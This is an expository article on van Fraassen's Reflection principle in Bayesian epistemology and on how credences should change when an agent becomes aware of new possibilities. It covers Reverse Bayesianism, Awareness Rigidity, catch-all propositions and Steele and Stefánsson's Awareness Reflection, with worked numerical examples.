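# Van Fraassen's Reflection principle when agents expect to become aware of new possibilities

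## What does Reflection require, and why do new possibilities threaten it?

The Reflection principle is a rule about how the beliefs you have now should fit the beliefs you expect to have later. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen put it forward in 1984, in a paper called *Belief and the Will*, and philosophers have argued about it ever since. It belongs to Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief, measured as a probability between 0 and 1, so someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow thinks rain exactly as likely as not. Bayesians hold that a person's credences at any one time should obey the laws of probability. They also have a rule for learning, conditionalisation: after you learn E, your new credence in A should equal your old credence in A given E. (Your credence in A given E, written P(A | E), is your credence in A and E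 together, divided by your credence in E.)

Reflection requires, loosely, that you trust your later self. If you are sure that by tomorrow evening you will be 70% confident that a friend has lied to you, and you don't expect anything to go wrong with your thinking in between, it is odd to be only 30% confident now. But this assumes that you will have the same possibilities in mind tomorrow as you do today, and people often come to consider things that had never occurred to them. Sometimes they even expect this, without being able to say what the new possibility will be. It is far from obvious what Reflection requires of them.

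### Van Fraassen's horse race

Stated exactly, Reflection requires that your credence in A, supposing your later credence in A will be r, should be r:

P(A | my later credence in A is r) = r

Van Fraassen's example is a horse race. Suppose his credence is 0.4 that tomorrow he will give a certain horse a 1/3 chance of winning, and 0.3 that he will do this and the horse will lose. Then his credence that he will do this and the horse will win is 0.1. So his credence that the horse will win, given that tomorrow he gives it a 1/3 chance, is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 1/4, but Reflection requires it to be 1/3.

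None of these numbers looks wrong alone, and together they break no law of probability. But he already regards tomorrow's opinion as too optimistic, which is strange because the opinion will be his own. He could remove the conflict by lowering the 0.3 to about 0.27, or by deciding that tomorrow's credence is more likely to be 1/4. The principle doesn't settle which, since, as *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) points out, it contains no recipe for removing such conflicts. Van Fraassen thought the agent must remove the conflict somehow because a bookmaker could otherwise use a Dutch book strategy against him, a series of bets that each look fair to him at the time and together guarantee him a loss.

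The principle can also be stated in terms of averages. Your expected later credence in A is the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, each weighted by how likely you now think it is. If you satisfy Reflection for every credence you might have, the laws of probability make your present credence equal to that average. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) has the principle in this form, for a gambler whose probability for an event should be a mixture of the probabilities the gambler might assign in the future. You can satisfy this condition and still be certain that your credence will change, but you can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

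### Where the principle comes from

For someone who expects to learn by conditionalising, Reflection looks less like an extra demand than a piece of bookkeeping. Suppose that before the race you will find out whether the track is wet or dry. These two propositions form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. Your credence in a wet track is 0.25. Your credence that the horse wins is 0.6 given a wet track and 0.2 given a dry one. The law of total probability, which holds for any partition E₁, E₂ and so on, is

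P(A) = Σ P(Eᵢ) P(A | Eᵢ)

and here it gives 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3. So far this concerns only today's credences. Now add that you will learn which proposition is true, and that you will conditionalise on it. Then 0.6 and 0.2 are also the two credences you might have tomorrow, and the sum is your expected later credence. It equals your present credence because it is the same sum.

The first version of Reflection also follows. As you see it, your credence tomorrow will be 0.6 if and only if the track is wet. Supposing that it will be 0.6 therefore amounts to supposing that the track is wet, and your credence given a wet track is 0.6. If several findings would each lead you to 0.6, the average over them is still 0.6.

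The balance can hold even when you know which way your credence will probably move. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, describe an analyst with two hypotheses about a repeated trial. On the first, the chance of success is exactly 1/2. On the second, it could be anything from 0 to 1, with no value favoured. The analyst starts undecided between them, sees five successes in a row, and then has a credence of about 0.84 in the second hypothesis. A sixth success, which now has a probability of about 0.80, would raise that credence to 0.90, while a failure would lower it to 0.60. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel exactly, so the expected later credence is still 0.84.

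Van Fraassen thought that conditionalisation and Reflection entail each other. Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, argued that neither entails the other. The derivation above supports him, since it assumed not only that you will conditionalise, but also that you are sure beforehand that you will and know your own conditional credences. Someone who will conditionalise perfectly but doubts it can violate Reflection. Conversely, someone who satisfies Reflection today may not conditionalise when tomorrow's evidence arrives. One can connect the two principles by adding assumptions about how well people know their own minds, but Weisberg thinks these are poor assumptions and that the principles rest on two largely independent norms.

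### When not to trust your later self

The best-known objections to Reflection are cases where you have good reason to think that your later self will be wrong. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects six kinds. In one, devised by David Christensen, you are about to take a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require you to be 99% confident now that you can fly. In William Talbott's case, you are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you know that you will eventually forget tonight's meal and remember only that you have spaghetti about one night in ten. Your later credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, but it would be absurd to adopt that credence while you are eating it. Maher, in *Diachronic Rationality*, considers a more ordinary case, in which someone rightly discounts the opinions he will form while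 drunk.

Van Fraassen (1995) likened most such examples to Ulysses foreseeing what the sirens' song would do to him, and moved to a weaker principle. Briggs instead qualified the original, holding that you should obey Reflection provided you are certain that you will conditionalise on whatever evidence you get and that this evidence will be true. The drug case fails one of these conditions, depending on how LSQ works. If it makes you misjudge your evidence, you don't expect to conditionalise, and if it plants false evidence, you don't expect your evidence to be true.

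Certainty is a lot to ask, so Briggs also gives a rule for agents who lack it. Your credence in a claim, supposing that your later credence in it will be r, should be r minus the amount by which you expect r to overshoot what your evidence will support. For example, you are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so persuasive that if he says "heads" you will become certain of heads. There is a 10% chance that he is only guessing, and half of his guesses are wrong, so the expected overshoot is 0.05. Your credence in heads, supposing that you will be certain of it, should therefore be 0.95.

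The mistakes an agent expects to make may also cancel out. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, who defended the principle in *Reflections on reflection* (1994), imagined a "Rational Joe" who sometimes gives evidence too much weight and sometimes too little, but expects no overall tilt. Joe satisfies Reflection without being certain that he will conditionalise. Briggs regards this as something of a lucky coincidence, which seems right, since it depends on Joe having no idea which way he is likely to err.

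In one of the six cases, Briggs thinks the agent should follow Reflection. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she also knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs says that if she expects to get true evidence and respond to it soundly, she should start doubting now instead of waiting for the contrary evidence to turn up. It is harder to say whether this applies to someone who expects new ideas instead of new evidence. Such a person isn't drugged or forgetful, and she may expect to think better than she does now. But Briggs's argument also assumes, even before the escape clause is added, that everything the agent might learn forms a partition of propositions in which she already has credences.

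### Coming to consider something new

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility that was previously absent from your reasoning. On their definition, this includes both learning a new concept and thinking of something you already knew. Early industrialists lacked the concept of a global greenhouse effect, while someone choosing a career may know that jobs affect people's health but not think of it. In both cases, the missing possibility plays no part in the decision.

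Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a tenant deciding whether to keep renting her flat or buy one. She has heard that the rent may go up, and she wants to know which choice is more likely to let her make ends meet. At first she considers two outcomes: the flat will be available at a higher rent, or at the same rent or less. With two choices, this makes four possibilities.

Then she realizes that the owner might sell, in which case she couldn't go on renting the flat at any price. This is an expansion, awareness growth that adds a possibility incompatible with all those considered before. She now has six possibilities. Next she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, which would matter to her only if she bought. This is a refinement, awareness growth that divides possibilities already considered into finer ones. For example, "Buy, and the rent goes up" becomes two possibilities,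 one with higher interest rates and one without. Only the possibilities in which she buys are divided, so she ends up with nine. Both kinds of growth can happen at once.

Reflection raises a question only for an agent who expects to become aware of more than she is now. An agent who is unaware of her own unawareness doesn't suspect that she has left anything out, so the omission doesn't influence what she thinks or does. Another agent suspects that her list of possibilities is incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson mention people who go to a film festival partly in the hope of discovering genres they have never heard of. This is anticipated awareness growth, which an agent predicts without being able to say what she will become aware of.

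### Where the derivation breaks

Suppose that, before the tenant thinks of a sale, her credence is 0.5 that her rent will rise and 0.5 that it will stay the same or fall. Her credence that she will make ends meet is 0.4 given the first and 0.9 given the second, so by the law of total probability her overall credence that she will make ends meet is 0.65. Nothing that happens later makes this calculation wrong. If she might learn only which way the rent goes, 0.65 is also her expected later credence, as with the wet and dry track.

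But suppose she next thinks of a sale. For the derivation to work, "the owner sells" would have to be among the propositions Eᵢ, and she would need a credence in it and a credence in making ends meet given it. She has neither, because she cannot yet entertain the proposition. It belongs to no partition of hers, so she cannot conditionalise on it. Her credence in making ends meet might drop to 0.5 once she sees the danger, and that figure appears nowhere in the sum. The derivation fails at the step that replaced today's conditional credences with tomorrow's credences.

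She has only come to see that the flat might be sold, not learned that it *will* be, and this has changed the set of possibilities over which she spreads her credence. Treating the change as learning a different proposition, such as "I have noticed that the owner might sell", doesn't help, because that proposition also mentions the sale and so was no more available to her beforehand.

Refinement causes the same problem less visibly. After she has thought of interest rates, "higher rent" and "same rent or less" may still cover every case, so her old partition still works. But she had no earlier credence in making ends meet given a rise in interest rates, and thinking about such a rise may change her overall credence in making ends meet even though she has not yet learned anything about the rent.

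The formal results were not meant for this situation. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* notes that van Fraassen assumed a fixed set of possible worlds when he argued that conditioning on evidence ensures that an agent satisfies his weaker principle. Metodiev and colleagues likewise require the rival accounts of the world to be "completely specified" at the start. They say that if merely contemplating future data gave an analyst reason to change her credences, her original model must have been "faulty or incomplete". The tenant's model is incomplete, but telling her so doesn't help her complete it.

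If she expects her awareness to grow, she can add a subjective catch-all, a proposition such as "something I have not thought of happens to the flat", and give it some credence, say 0.1. The catch-all covers the sale without naming it. This still doesn't restore the derivation, because she will later consider something more definite than the catch-all, and she has no credences conditional on that.

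However, she already understands the proposition that she will make ends meet. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish predicting *what* you will become aware of from predicting how it may affect your credences in propositions you already grasp. A tenant who has had unpleasant surprises from landlords before might expect that thinking harder will make her less confident about her budget, without knowing what she will think of. Reflection compares her present credence with her expected later one. Conditionalisation can no longer supply that expected credence, so she would need another way to arrive at it.

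## How should credences change once a new possibility comes to mind?

The best-known answer comes from two economists, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Under their rule, Reverse Bayesianism, becoming aware of a new possibility should not change the ratio of your credences in old, mutually exclusive propositions. If you thought rain four times as likely as snow before you considered mist, you should still think so afterwards. There is little to object to in the setting for which Karni and Vierø proved their result, but problems arise when philosophers apply the rule to propositions in general.

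### Building states from acts and consequences

Decision theorists usually take the list of possible states of the world as given. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (a 2010 working paper, published in final form in 2013), Karni and Vierø instead build the list from the acts the agent thinks she can perform and the consequences she thinks they might have. A state is a function that assigns one consequence to every act, and so settles everything the agent is uncertain about.

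Suppose the tenant can rent or buy, and that with either choice she will make ends meet or fall into debt. Two acts and two consequences give four states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If she rents | ends meet | ends meet | debt | debt |
| If she buys | ends meet | debt | ends meet | debt |

If she thinks of a third consequence, such as losing her home, each act has three possible results and there are nine states. Four are old and five are new, so this is an expansion. If she instead thinks of a third act, such as moving in with her sister, there are eight states. This is a refinement, because each old state splits in two depending on how things would go at her sister's.

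Karni and Vierø derive credences from preferences. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility at each level of awareness, and add axioms that link her preferences before and after. One is "invariant risk preferences", which requires her to rank lotteries over the old consequences as she did before. For new consequences they add "awareness consistency". If two acts have the same results as each other in all the new states, she ranks them as she would have ranked them on the old states alone. For new acts, which split each old state into a set of finer ones, the corresponding axiom is "projection consistency". An expected-utility maximiser who satisfies these axioms must keep the ratios between her old credences.

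It is easy to see why. Suppose that a prize worth 10 units of utility if state 1 obtains is exactly as attractive to her as a prize worth 20 if state 2 obtains. Then she must think state 1 twice as likely as state 2. Neither bet pays anything in the new states, so awareness consistency keeps her indifferent between them, and the prizes are still worth 10 and 20. She must therefore still think state 1 twice as likely. If P stands for her credences before the growth and P⁺ for those after it, then for any two old states s and s′ to which she gave some credence

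P⁺(s) / P⁺(s′) = P(s) / P(s′)

where, after a refinement, s and s′ stand for the sets of finer states that replaced them.

The rule doesn't determine the new possibility's probability. If the new states get a total credence of 0.25, each old state keeps three quarters of its credence, and if they get 0.01, each keeps 99%. Karni and Vierø don't regard this as a serious gap, since ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine an agent's starting credences either. The "reverse" in the name fits because the rule adds possibilities and takes credence from the old ones in proportion, whereas conditionalisation removes possibilities and shares out their credence among the rest in proportion. If the agent later learned that none of the new states obtained, conditionalising would restore her original credences.

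### Bradley's case for changing as little as possible

Richard Bradley defended a broader version of the rule in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) describes his example about tomorrow's weather. You are considering whether it will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and whether it will be hot or cold. If you then think of humidity, each of your eight possibilities splits in two. Bradley thinks your credence that it will be cold and cloudy should not change, because discovering that your categories were too coarse "does not give one any reason to change one's attitude" to them. If you instead think of mist, and take it to exclude the other four kinds of weather, your old credences may have to shrink. But if you gave 0.4 to rainy and cold and 0.1 to snowy and cold, the first should still be four times the second.

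This rests on the idea that a rational agent changes her beliefs only as far as her experience forces her to. Conditionalisation fits this idea because it doesn't change your credences conditional on what you learn. Bradley applies the same idea to awareness growth. Thinking of mist gives you no information about how rain compares with snow, so your beliefs about how the old possibilities compare, which he calls relational beliefs, should stay the same. Your new credences, conditional on the old possibilities, should therefore equal your old credences.

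Steele and Stefánsson call this principle Awareness Rigidity. For every old proposition A, it requires that

P⁺(A | T*) = P(A)

where T* is the proposition that used to exhaust the possibilities. (If several propositions did, T* is the one that covers the fewest possibilities now.) Once the tenant has thought of a sale, T* is "the flat is available at a higher rent, or at the same rent or less". After a refinement that divides every old possibility, T* still covers everything, so the equation becomes P⁺(A) = P(A) and none of her old credences may move.

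Awareness Rigidity is weaker than the ratio rule when the growth is an expansion. Before the tenant thought of a sale, her credence was 0.65 that she would make ends meet and 0.35 that she would fall into debt. Suppose she now gives a sale 0.25, and thinks she would have only a 5% chance of making ends meet if it happened. Her credence in making ends meet given no sale can stay at 0.65, as Awareness Rigidity requires. But her overall credence in making ends meet is now 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the ratio of making ends meet to debt has fallen from nearly 2:1 to 1:1. The ratio can change while Awareness Rigidity holds because making ends meet is possible both with and without a sale. In Karni and Vierø's model no old state can overlap with a new one, so this cannot happen to the states covered by their rule.

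### When a new idea bears on an old question

Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples to Reverse Bayesianism rely on this kind of overlap. Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered Einstein's special theory of relativity, but they could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Becoming aware of the theory changed their relative confidence in the two answers. However, the physicists also came to accept the theory, presumably because they had evidence for it, so the example doesn't fully isolate the effect of becoming aware of it.

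A domestic example isolates the effect better. You see your partner, who told you she would be working late, go into your best friend's house, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, a possibility you hadn't thought of. You become less confident that they are having an affair rather than just being friends. Suppose you gave an affair 0.9 and friendship 0.1, and you now give the party 0.4 and assume that if they are planning one, they are only friends. Even if you keep the 9:1 ratio conditional on there being no party, your credences become 0.54 in an affair and 0.46 in friendship. The suggestion might itself be evidence, because the person who made it might know something, but your credences would surely have moved in much the same way if you had thought of the party yourself.

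Both of these examples are expansions, and Awareness Rigidity can accommodate them. Steele and Stefánsson's third example is a refinement. If it works, it refutes both principles. You are going to a cinema that shows foreign-language films, and you wonder whether tonight's will be in French or German and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. Then you realize that the language might be easy or difficult, which matters because your French and German are poor. You know that the owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You therefore become more confident that the film is a thriller. But your realization only divided each old possibility into finer ones, so both principles require your credence in a thriller to stay the same.

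Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that you had most of the materials for the inference to a thriller but not the link between them, which the idea of language difficulty supplied. On this view, you aren't just correcting sloppy reasoning when you come to expect a thriller, even though you knew about the owner all along. This seems right, because a person can't be faulted for failing to reason with a concept that wasn't available to her. Someone who holds ideally rational agents to a higher standard might still think you should have expected a thriller from the start, and for that reader Anna Mahtani's coin is a better test.

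### The other side of the coin

You are about to see a ten pence coin tossed, and you know the coin is fair. Your credence is 0.5 in HEADS and 0.5 in TAILS. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so your credence in LION, the proposition that the coin lands lion up, is also 0.5. As far as you are aware, TAILS and LION are true in exactly the same circumstances. Then you become aware that some ten pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead, and so you become aware of a new proposition, STONE, that the coin lands Stonehenge up.

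HEADS and TAILS exclude each other, so by Reverse Bayesianism the ratio of your credences in them must stay at 1:1. They are also the only two ways the coin can land, so each credence must stay at 0.5. HEADS and LION exclude each other too, and the ratio of your credences in them was also 1:1, so your credence in LION must stay at 0.5. But your credence in TAILS is now the sum of your credences in LION and STONE, so your credence in STONE must be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though you are now aware of that design.

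The sensible response is to keep HEADS and TAILS at 0.5 each and take STONE's share from LION alone, leaving, say, 0.45 for LION and 0.05 for STONE. This also violates Awareness Rigidity. The smallest proposition that used to exhaust the possibilities is "HEADS or LION", and your credence in LION given that proposition drops from 0.5 to 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. If you obeyed Awareness Rigidity and still gave STONE 0.05, HEADS and LION would have to get 0.475 each. Your credence in TAILS would then rise to 0.525 because of a picture on the back, even though you know the coin is fair.

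Exempting the pair HEADS and LION would not repair the rule, as a second case from Mahtani shows. You are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob, and therefore 0.5 to the singer being a tenant, since Bob is the only tenant you are aware of. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It is natural to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and to become more confident that the singer is a tenant. In the coin case, that would mean keeping HEADS and LION equally likely and letting TAILS rise. Your initial credences had the same structure in both cases, so no rule based only on those credences can get both right.

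Mahtani concludes that agents have dispositional attitudes even to possibilities that are not available to their consciousness. A first-time visitor would be mildly surprised to hear of another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished. She thinks this difference must come from something already in their minds. One can accept the counterexample without accepting this conclusion. What you know about fair coins explains why the design on the back shouldn't affect the odds, and nothing comparable ties the number of tenants to the odds that one of them is singing. Whether or not her conclusion is right, the old ratios are not enough to determine the new ones.

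### Attempts to save the rule

A defender of Reverse Bayesianism can deny that the old propositions remain the same when awareness grows. Perhaps "they are having an affair" expresses one proposition before you think of the party and a different one afterwards, in which case the rule doesn't relate your credences in the two. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, because a representation of the agent's own point of view would more naturally treat her as considering the same hypothesis throughout. Mahtani warns that the rule would have no content if every change in awareness produced a new set of propositions.

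The reply also works badly for the coin. Suppose that TAILS used to mean what LION means now. Then only the ratio of the credences in HEADS and LION must stay the same, so the credence in HEADS falls below one half as soon as STONE gets any credence. Supposing instead that LION used to mean what TAILS means now gives the right answer for the coin, but the parallel choice gives the wrong answer for the singer in the shower. The defender would have to work out what the new credences should be before deciding what the old propositions were.

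Another reply grants that the ratios change, but holds that the change comes from something the agent learns after the awareness growth, not from the growth itself. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) models this process precisely. Suppose a patient has a credence of 1/2 that he has disease A, 1/4 that he has B and 1/4 that he has C. His doctor calls to say that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient first extends his credences to the variants, perhaps giving each 1/8, and then conditionalises on not having C2. This gives him credences of 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. The ratio of A to B is still 2:1, while the ratio of A to C has risen from 2:1 to 4:1, which is reasonable because the tests ruled out part of C.

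This account works well when an agent gets news and a new idea together, but it doesn't save Reverse Bayesianism in the disputed cases, where the agent gets the idea without the news. You merely think of difficulty as something that varies, and your credences shift even though nobody has told you that tonight's film is in easy German. Steele and Stefánsson call the supposed second step an odd, spontaneous learning event, and regard the whole reply as ad hoc. Mahtani adds that giving the new possibility zero credence at the first step and raising it at the second won't work, because conditionalisation cannot raise a credence from zero.

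Piermont's model gives little guidance about the film even if you do get some news. Suppose you learned that the language was easy. Both thrillers and comedies can have easy language, so the model would allow almost any new credence in a thriller, as long as whatever had zero credence before still had zero. Piermont also accepts that awareness alone can be informative. In his example, a card player thinks his opponent is irrational, then discovers that the game has two variants. He learns the rules of neither, but he now thinks it much more likely that his opponent is playing sensibly by different rules.

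### When the old ratios do persist

Steele and Stefánsson keep a restricted version of the ratio rule, on which the ratio between two credences stays the same if the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to the pair compared. If the tenant thinks noisy neighbours are twice as likely as quiet ones, becoming aware of a possible sale gives her no reason to revise that ratio, because a sale has no bearing on how noisy the neighbours are.

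For an expansion, write N for the new possibilities taken together. The law of total probability gives

P⁺(A) = P⁺(T*) P⁺(A | T*) + P⁺(N) P⁺(A | N)

and likewise for B. Suppose that Awareness Rigidity holds for these two propositions, so that P⁺(A | T*) and P⁺(B | T*) are just the old credences. Suppose also that the new possibilities are irrelevant to the comparison, either because A and B are both ruled out given N or because their ratio given N is the same as their old ratio. Then the overall ratio cannot change.

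An earlier version of this principle required only irrelevance, and Mahtani's coin example refuted it. HEADS and LION are both incompatible with STONE, so STONE counted as irrelevant to them and the ratio of the agent's credences in them had to stay the same. Adding Awareness Rigidity as a condition removes the counterexample, but it also makes the principle a theorem of probability. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that the principle describes when the ratios will persist but doesn't specify what the agent should do. They doubt that any general conservative rule exists, because there is no clear boundary between the credences that a growth in awareness affects and those it doesn't. They leave open whether Awareness Rigidity holds for expansions, where they have no counterexample to it.

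### Why the usual arguments give different answers

Counterexamples rest on judgements about cases, so one might prefer to derive a rule from the arguments for conditionalisation. Pettigrew tries this with six of those arguments in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* All six support conditionalisation as the rule for new evidence, but they support three different norms for awareness growth.

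Two of the arguments show that a plan to conditionalise has the highest expected value, whether practical or in accuracy. Calculating this requires knowing what you would believe under the plan in each possible world. The worlds you can now describe don't specify how your awareness will grow, so you can't do the calculation, and the result is a norm that Pettigrew calls Anything Goes. Two other arguments show that you are open to a sure loss of money or accuracy unless your present credences are a weighted average of those you might adopt later. This requirement, his Weak Reflection Principle, still applies when awareness grows, but it rules out very little. Suppose your credence that your friend Jan is on the left is 1/2. You could plan to lower it to 5/12 if you come to divide the left into socialists and communists, as long as you also plan to raise it to 7/12 if you come to divide the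 right instead.

The remaining two arguments use your present credences to evaluate the new ones directly. For refinements, they support Conservatism, the norm that your old credences should all stay the same. For expansions, they again support nothing stronger than Anything Goes. Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict. Suppose you gave credence 1/3 to each of three possibilities: Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. If you then discovered that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, you might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, which would raise your credence that she is a liberal to 1/2. This example is less convincing than the coin, because it depends on treating the four labels equally, and dividing conservatives too would change the credences again. But Pettigrew claims only that such a response is permissible.

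Pettigrew thinks the direct arguments go wrong by assuming that your old credences keep their authority. New evidence usually leaves that authority intact, because you had already considered that you might receive that evidence. A new possibility comes as a surprise, and it can lead you to ask whether you would have started with these credences had you known of it. Normally, only credences related to the new possibility lose their authority. For example, coming to see a new way of classifying Jan's politics gives you no reason to doubt what you had for breakfast. Pettigrew thinks no norms govern when old credences should lose their authority, though there are facts about when they tend to.

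Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, models something similar with second-order beliefs, which are credences about which set of credences to trust. Suppose an agent has 0.9 confidence in a set that makes p and not-p equally likely, and 0.1 in a set that makes p twice as likely as not-p. She acts on the set she has the most confidence in, so she treats p and not-p as equally likely. Then she becomes aware of a new proposition q. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't settle how to divide her credences in p and not-p between q and not-q, so many new sets of credences preserve the 1:1 ratio of p to not-p. If she spreads her 0.9 evenly over ten of these, each gets 0.09. If she puts the whole 0.1 on a single set that preserves the 2:1 ratio, she now has the most confidence in that set and treats p as twice as likely as not-p. She would seem to an observer to have violated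 Reverse Bayesianism, although she followed it for each set of credences and for her confidence in them.

Schipper presents this as either a criticism of the rule or a generalisation of it, suited to experiences that make an agent doubt her starting point. The switch depends heavily on her acting on a single favourite set. If she averaged over all the sets, weighting each by her confidence in it, her credence in p would be about 0.52 both before and after she thought of q.

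## Should present credences match those expected after new possibilities come to mind?

Suppose a woman planning a day out has thought of two kinds of weather, sunny and cloudy, and gives each a credence of 0.5. She is sure that by this evening she will have thought of a third kind, though she can't yet say what it will be. She is also sure that she will give it 0.2 and keep the ratio between the other two at 1:1, as Reverse Bayesianism requires. She therefore expects to give sunny 0.4, and since she gives it 0.5 now, she violates Reflection. She even violates the weaker principle that van Fraassen adopted in 1995. As *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* explains, that principle requires only that a present credence lie between the lowest and highest credences the agent might have later.

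Her plan for this evening seems reasonable, so the problem is probably her present credences. They leave no room for a third kind of weather, though she already expects to take one seriously. Pettigrew points out that such an omission exposes a bettor to a loss with no chance of a gain. At her credences, she would pay 0.5 for a bet that returns 1 if it is sunny, and 0.5 for another that returns 1 if it is cloudy. She gets her money back if it is sunny or cloudy, and loses all of it otherwise. Pettigrew has in mind someone who has just discovered that her list of possibilities was incomplete, but this woman already knows that hers is.

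### Making room for the unknown

She can remove the mismatch today by adding a subjective catch-all, "some weather I haven't thought of", and giving it 0.2. That leaves 0.4 each for sunny and clouded, which is what she expects to give them this evening. When mist occurs to her, she will divide the catch-all into mist and whatever she still hasn't thought of. This makes the discovery formally a refinement rather than an expansion, because it only splits a possibility that was already on her list. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that, in a sense, nobody can anticipate a true expansion. Piermont describes the same device, an event that collects "that which is not yet understood" and shrinks with each discovery.

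This makes her present and later credences comparable, because both cover the same three propositions (sunny, clouded and the catch-all) and add up to 1 over them. Her later credences will also cover some finer propositions, but we can apply Reflection without those.

For Steele and Stefánsson, the subjective catch-all stands only for what the agent suspects she has left out, not for the set of all possibilities of which she is unaware. To make sense of that set, she would need to grasp some universal set of possibilities and subtract the ones she can describe, and they doubt that anyone could. In their view, the catch-all differs only in degree from vague propositions that people use all the time. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may consider that "some unusual road incident occurs" without listing collisions and swooping magpies. She can give this a credence without knowing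 the details. Similarly, the woman planning her day can base her credence of 0.2 on how often her lists have turned out to be incomplete.

An agent's choices can also reveal what she thinks of her catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a policymaker considering solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. She would rather go ahead given any outcome she can describe, but all things considered she prefers not to. If she maximises expected utility, she must think the catch-all is likely enough, and bad enough, to outweigh the outcomes she can describe.

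They don't attribute a catch-all to agents who are unaware of their own unawareness. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends catch-alls more generally and treats all awareness growth as refinement. This dispute matters little here, because agents who expect their awareness to grow can have a catch-all on either view.

### Trusting a more aware self

Showing that a catch-all can bring present and expected credences into line doesn't show that they ought to match. Steele and Stefánsson argue that they should, using a choice between going to the beach and staying at home to finish a television series. How pleasant the beach will be depends on the weather, and you give credence 0.4 to sunny, 0.4 to clouded and 0.2 to the catch-all. Suppose you expect that once you have worked out what the catch-all contains, you will be more confident that the weather will be neither sunny nor clouded.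 You don't expect to be any less rational or informed by then. They say you should therefore become more confident of this now. Your later self will be just like you except for being more aware, so it is hard to see why you wouldn't trust its judgment.

The argument allows you to expect your credences to change. You may think that filling in the catch-all could raise or lower your credence in it, as long as you expect the possible increases and decreases to balance out. The argument doesn't apply if you expect the new awareness to come with an epistemic interference, such as a mind-altering drug.

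How persuasive this is depends on whether greater awareness makes someone a better judge. If you expect to conditionalise on new evidence, the law of total probability guarantees that your present credences match your expected later ones. For new possibilities, the only support is the thought that someone who is aware of everything you are, and more, is better placed to judge. That is plausible, but Pettigrew thinks that several different sets of credences can be rational given the same evidence. If a new possibility only makes you swap one such set for another, your later credences will be no better, and you have less reason to defer to them.

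Still, a change you can foresee makes your credences less accurate overall than they could have been. Suppose you give sunny weather a credence of 0.5 now and will give it 0.3 later, without learning anything in between. One way to measure the inaccuracy of a credence is to square its distance from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false. Your two credences then have a total inaccuracy of 0.74 if it is sunny and 0.34 if it isn't. A credence of 0.4 at both times would have lower totals, 0.72 and 0.32. Pettigrew, who describes this kind of case, thinks it can still be rational to change your mind when the later time comes, because you can no longer choose to have had 0.4 throughout. But he agrees that it would be irrational to choose such a course at the outset. Someone who only predicts the change hasn't quite chosen it, though she can still adjust her first credence.

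### Two forms of Awareness Reflection

Steele and Stefánsson call their principle Awareness Reflection. In its conditional form, it requires that for every proposition A the agent already grasps,

P(A | P⁺) = P⁺(A)

On the right, P⁺ stands for credences she might have once she is more aware. On the left, it is short for the proposition that she *will* have those credences and will otherwise be as rational and well informed as she is now. For example, her credence in sunny should be 0.6 on the supposition that she will give it 0.6 and that only her awareness will have changed.

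The agent won't know in advance which credences she will end up with, so it isn't obvious what this form requires of her credence in A today. The expectational form is more helpful. If P⁺₁, P⁺₂ and so on are the sets of credences she might have later, then

P(A) = Σ P(P⁺ᵢ) P⁺ᵢ(A)

A tenant who hasn't yet thought that her landlord might sell the flat has a credence of 0.65 that she will make ends meet. From past experience with landlords, she thinks there is a 40% chance that further thought will lower this to 0.5 and a 60% chance that it will stay at 0.65. Her expected later credence is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.59. Awareness Reflection requires her to be 59% confident today, even though she has no idea what she might think of. She has to rely on her past experience for this figure because she could not reach it by conditionalisation.

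The two forms are equivalent only under certain assumptions. To get from the conditional form to the expectational one, the agent must be certain that exactly one candidate will describe her later credences, give each candidate nonzero credence, and be certain of no interference. By the law of total probability, P(A) is then the sum of the terms P(P⁺ᵢ) P(A | P⁺ᵢ), and she can use the conditional form to replace each P(A | P⁺ᵢ) with P⁺ᵢ(A).

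Going the other way takes one more assumption, that she will be certain of her own credences when she has them. Apply the expectational form to the proposition "A is true and my later credences are P⁺ⱼ". Every candidate except P⁺ⱼ gives this proposition zero, and P⁺ⱼ gives it the same credence as A. The sum therefore shrinks to a single term:

P(A and P⁺ⱼ) = P(P⁺ⱼ) P⁺ⱼ(A)

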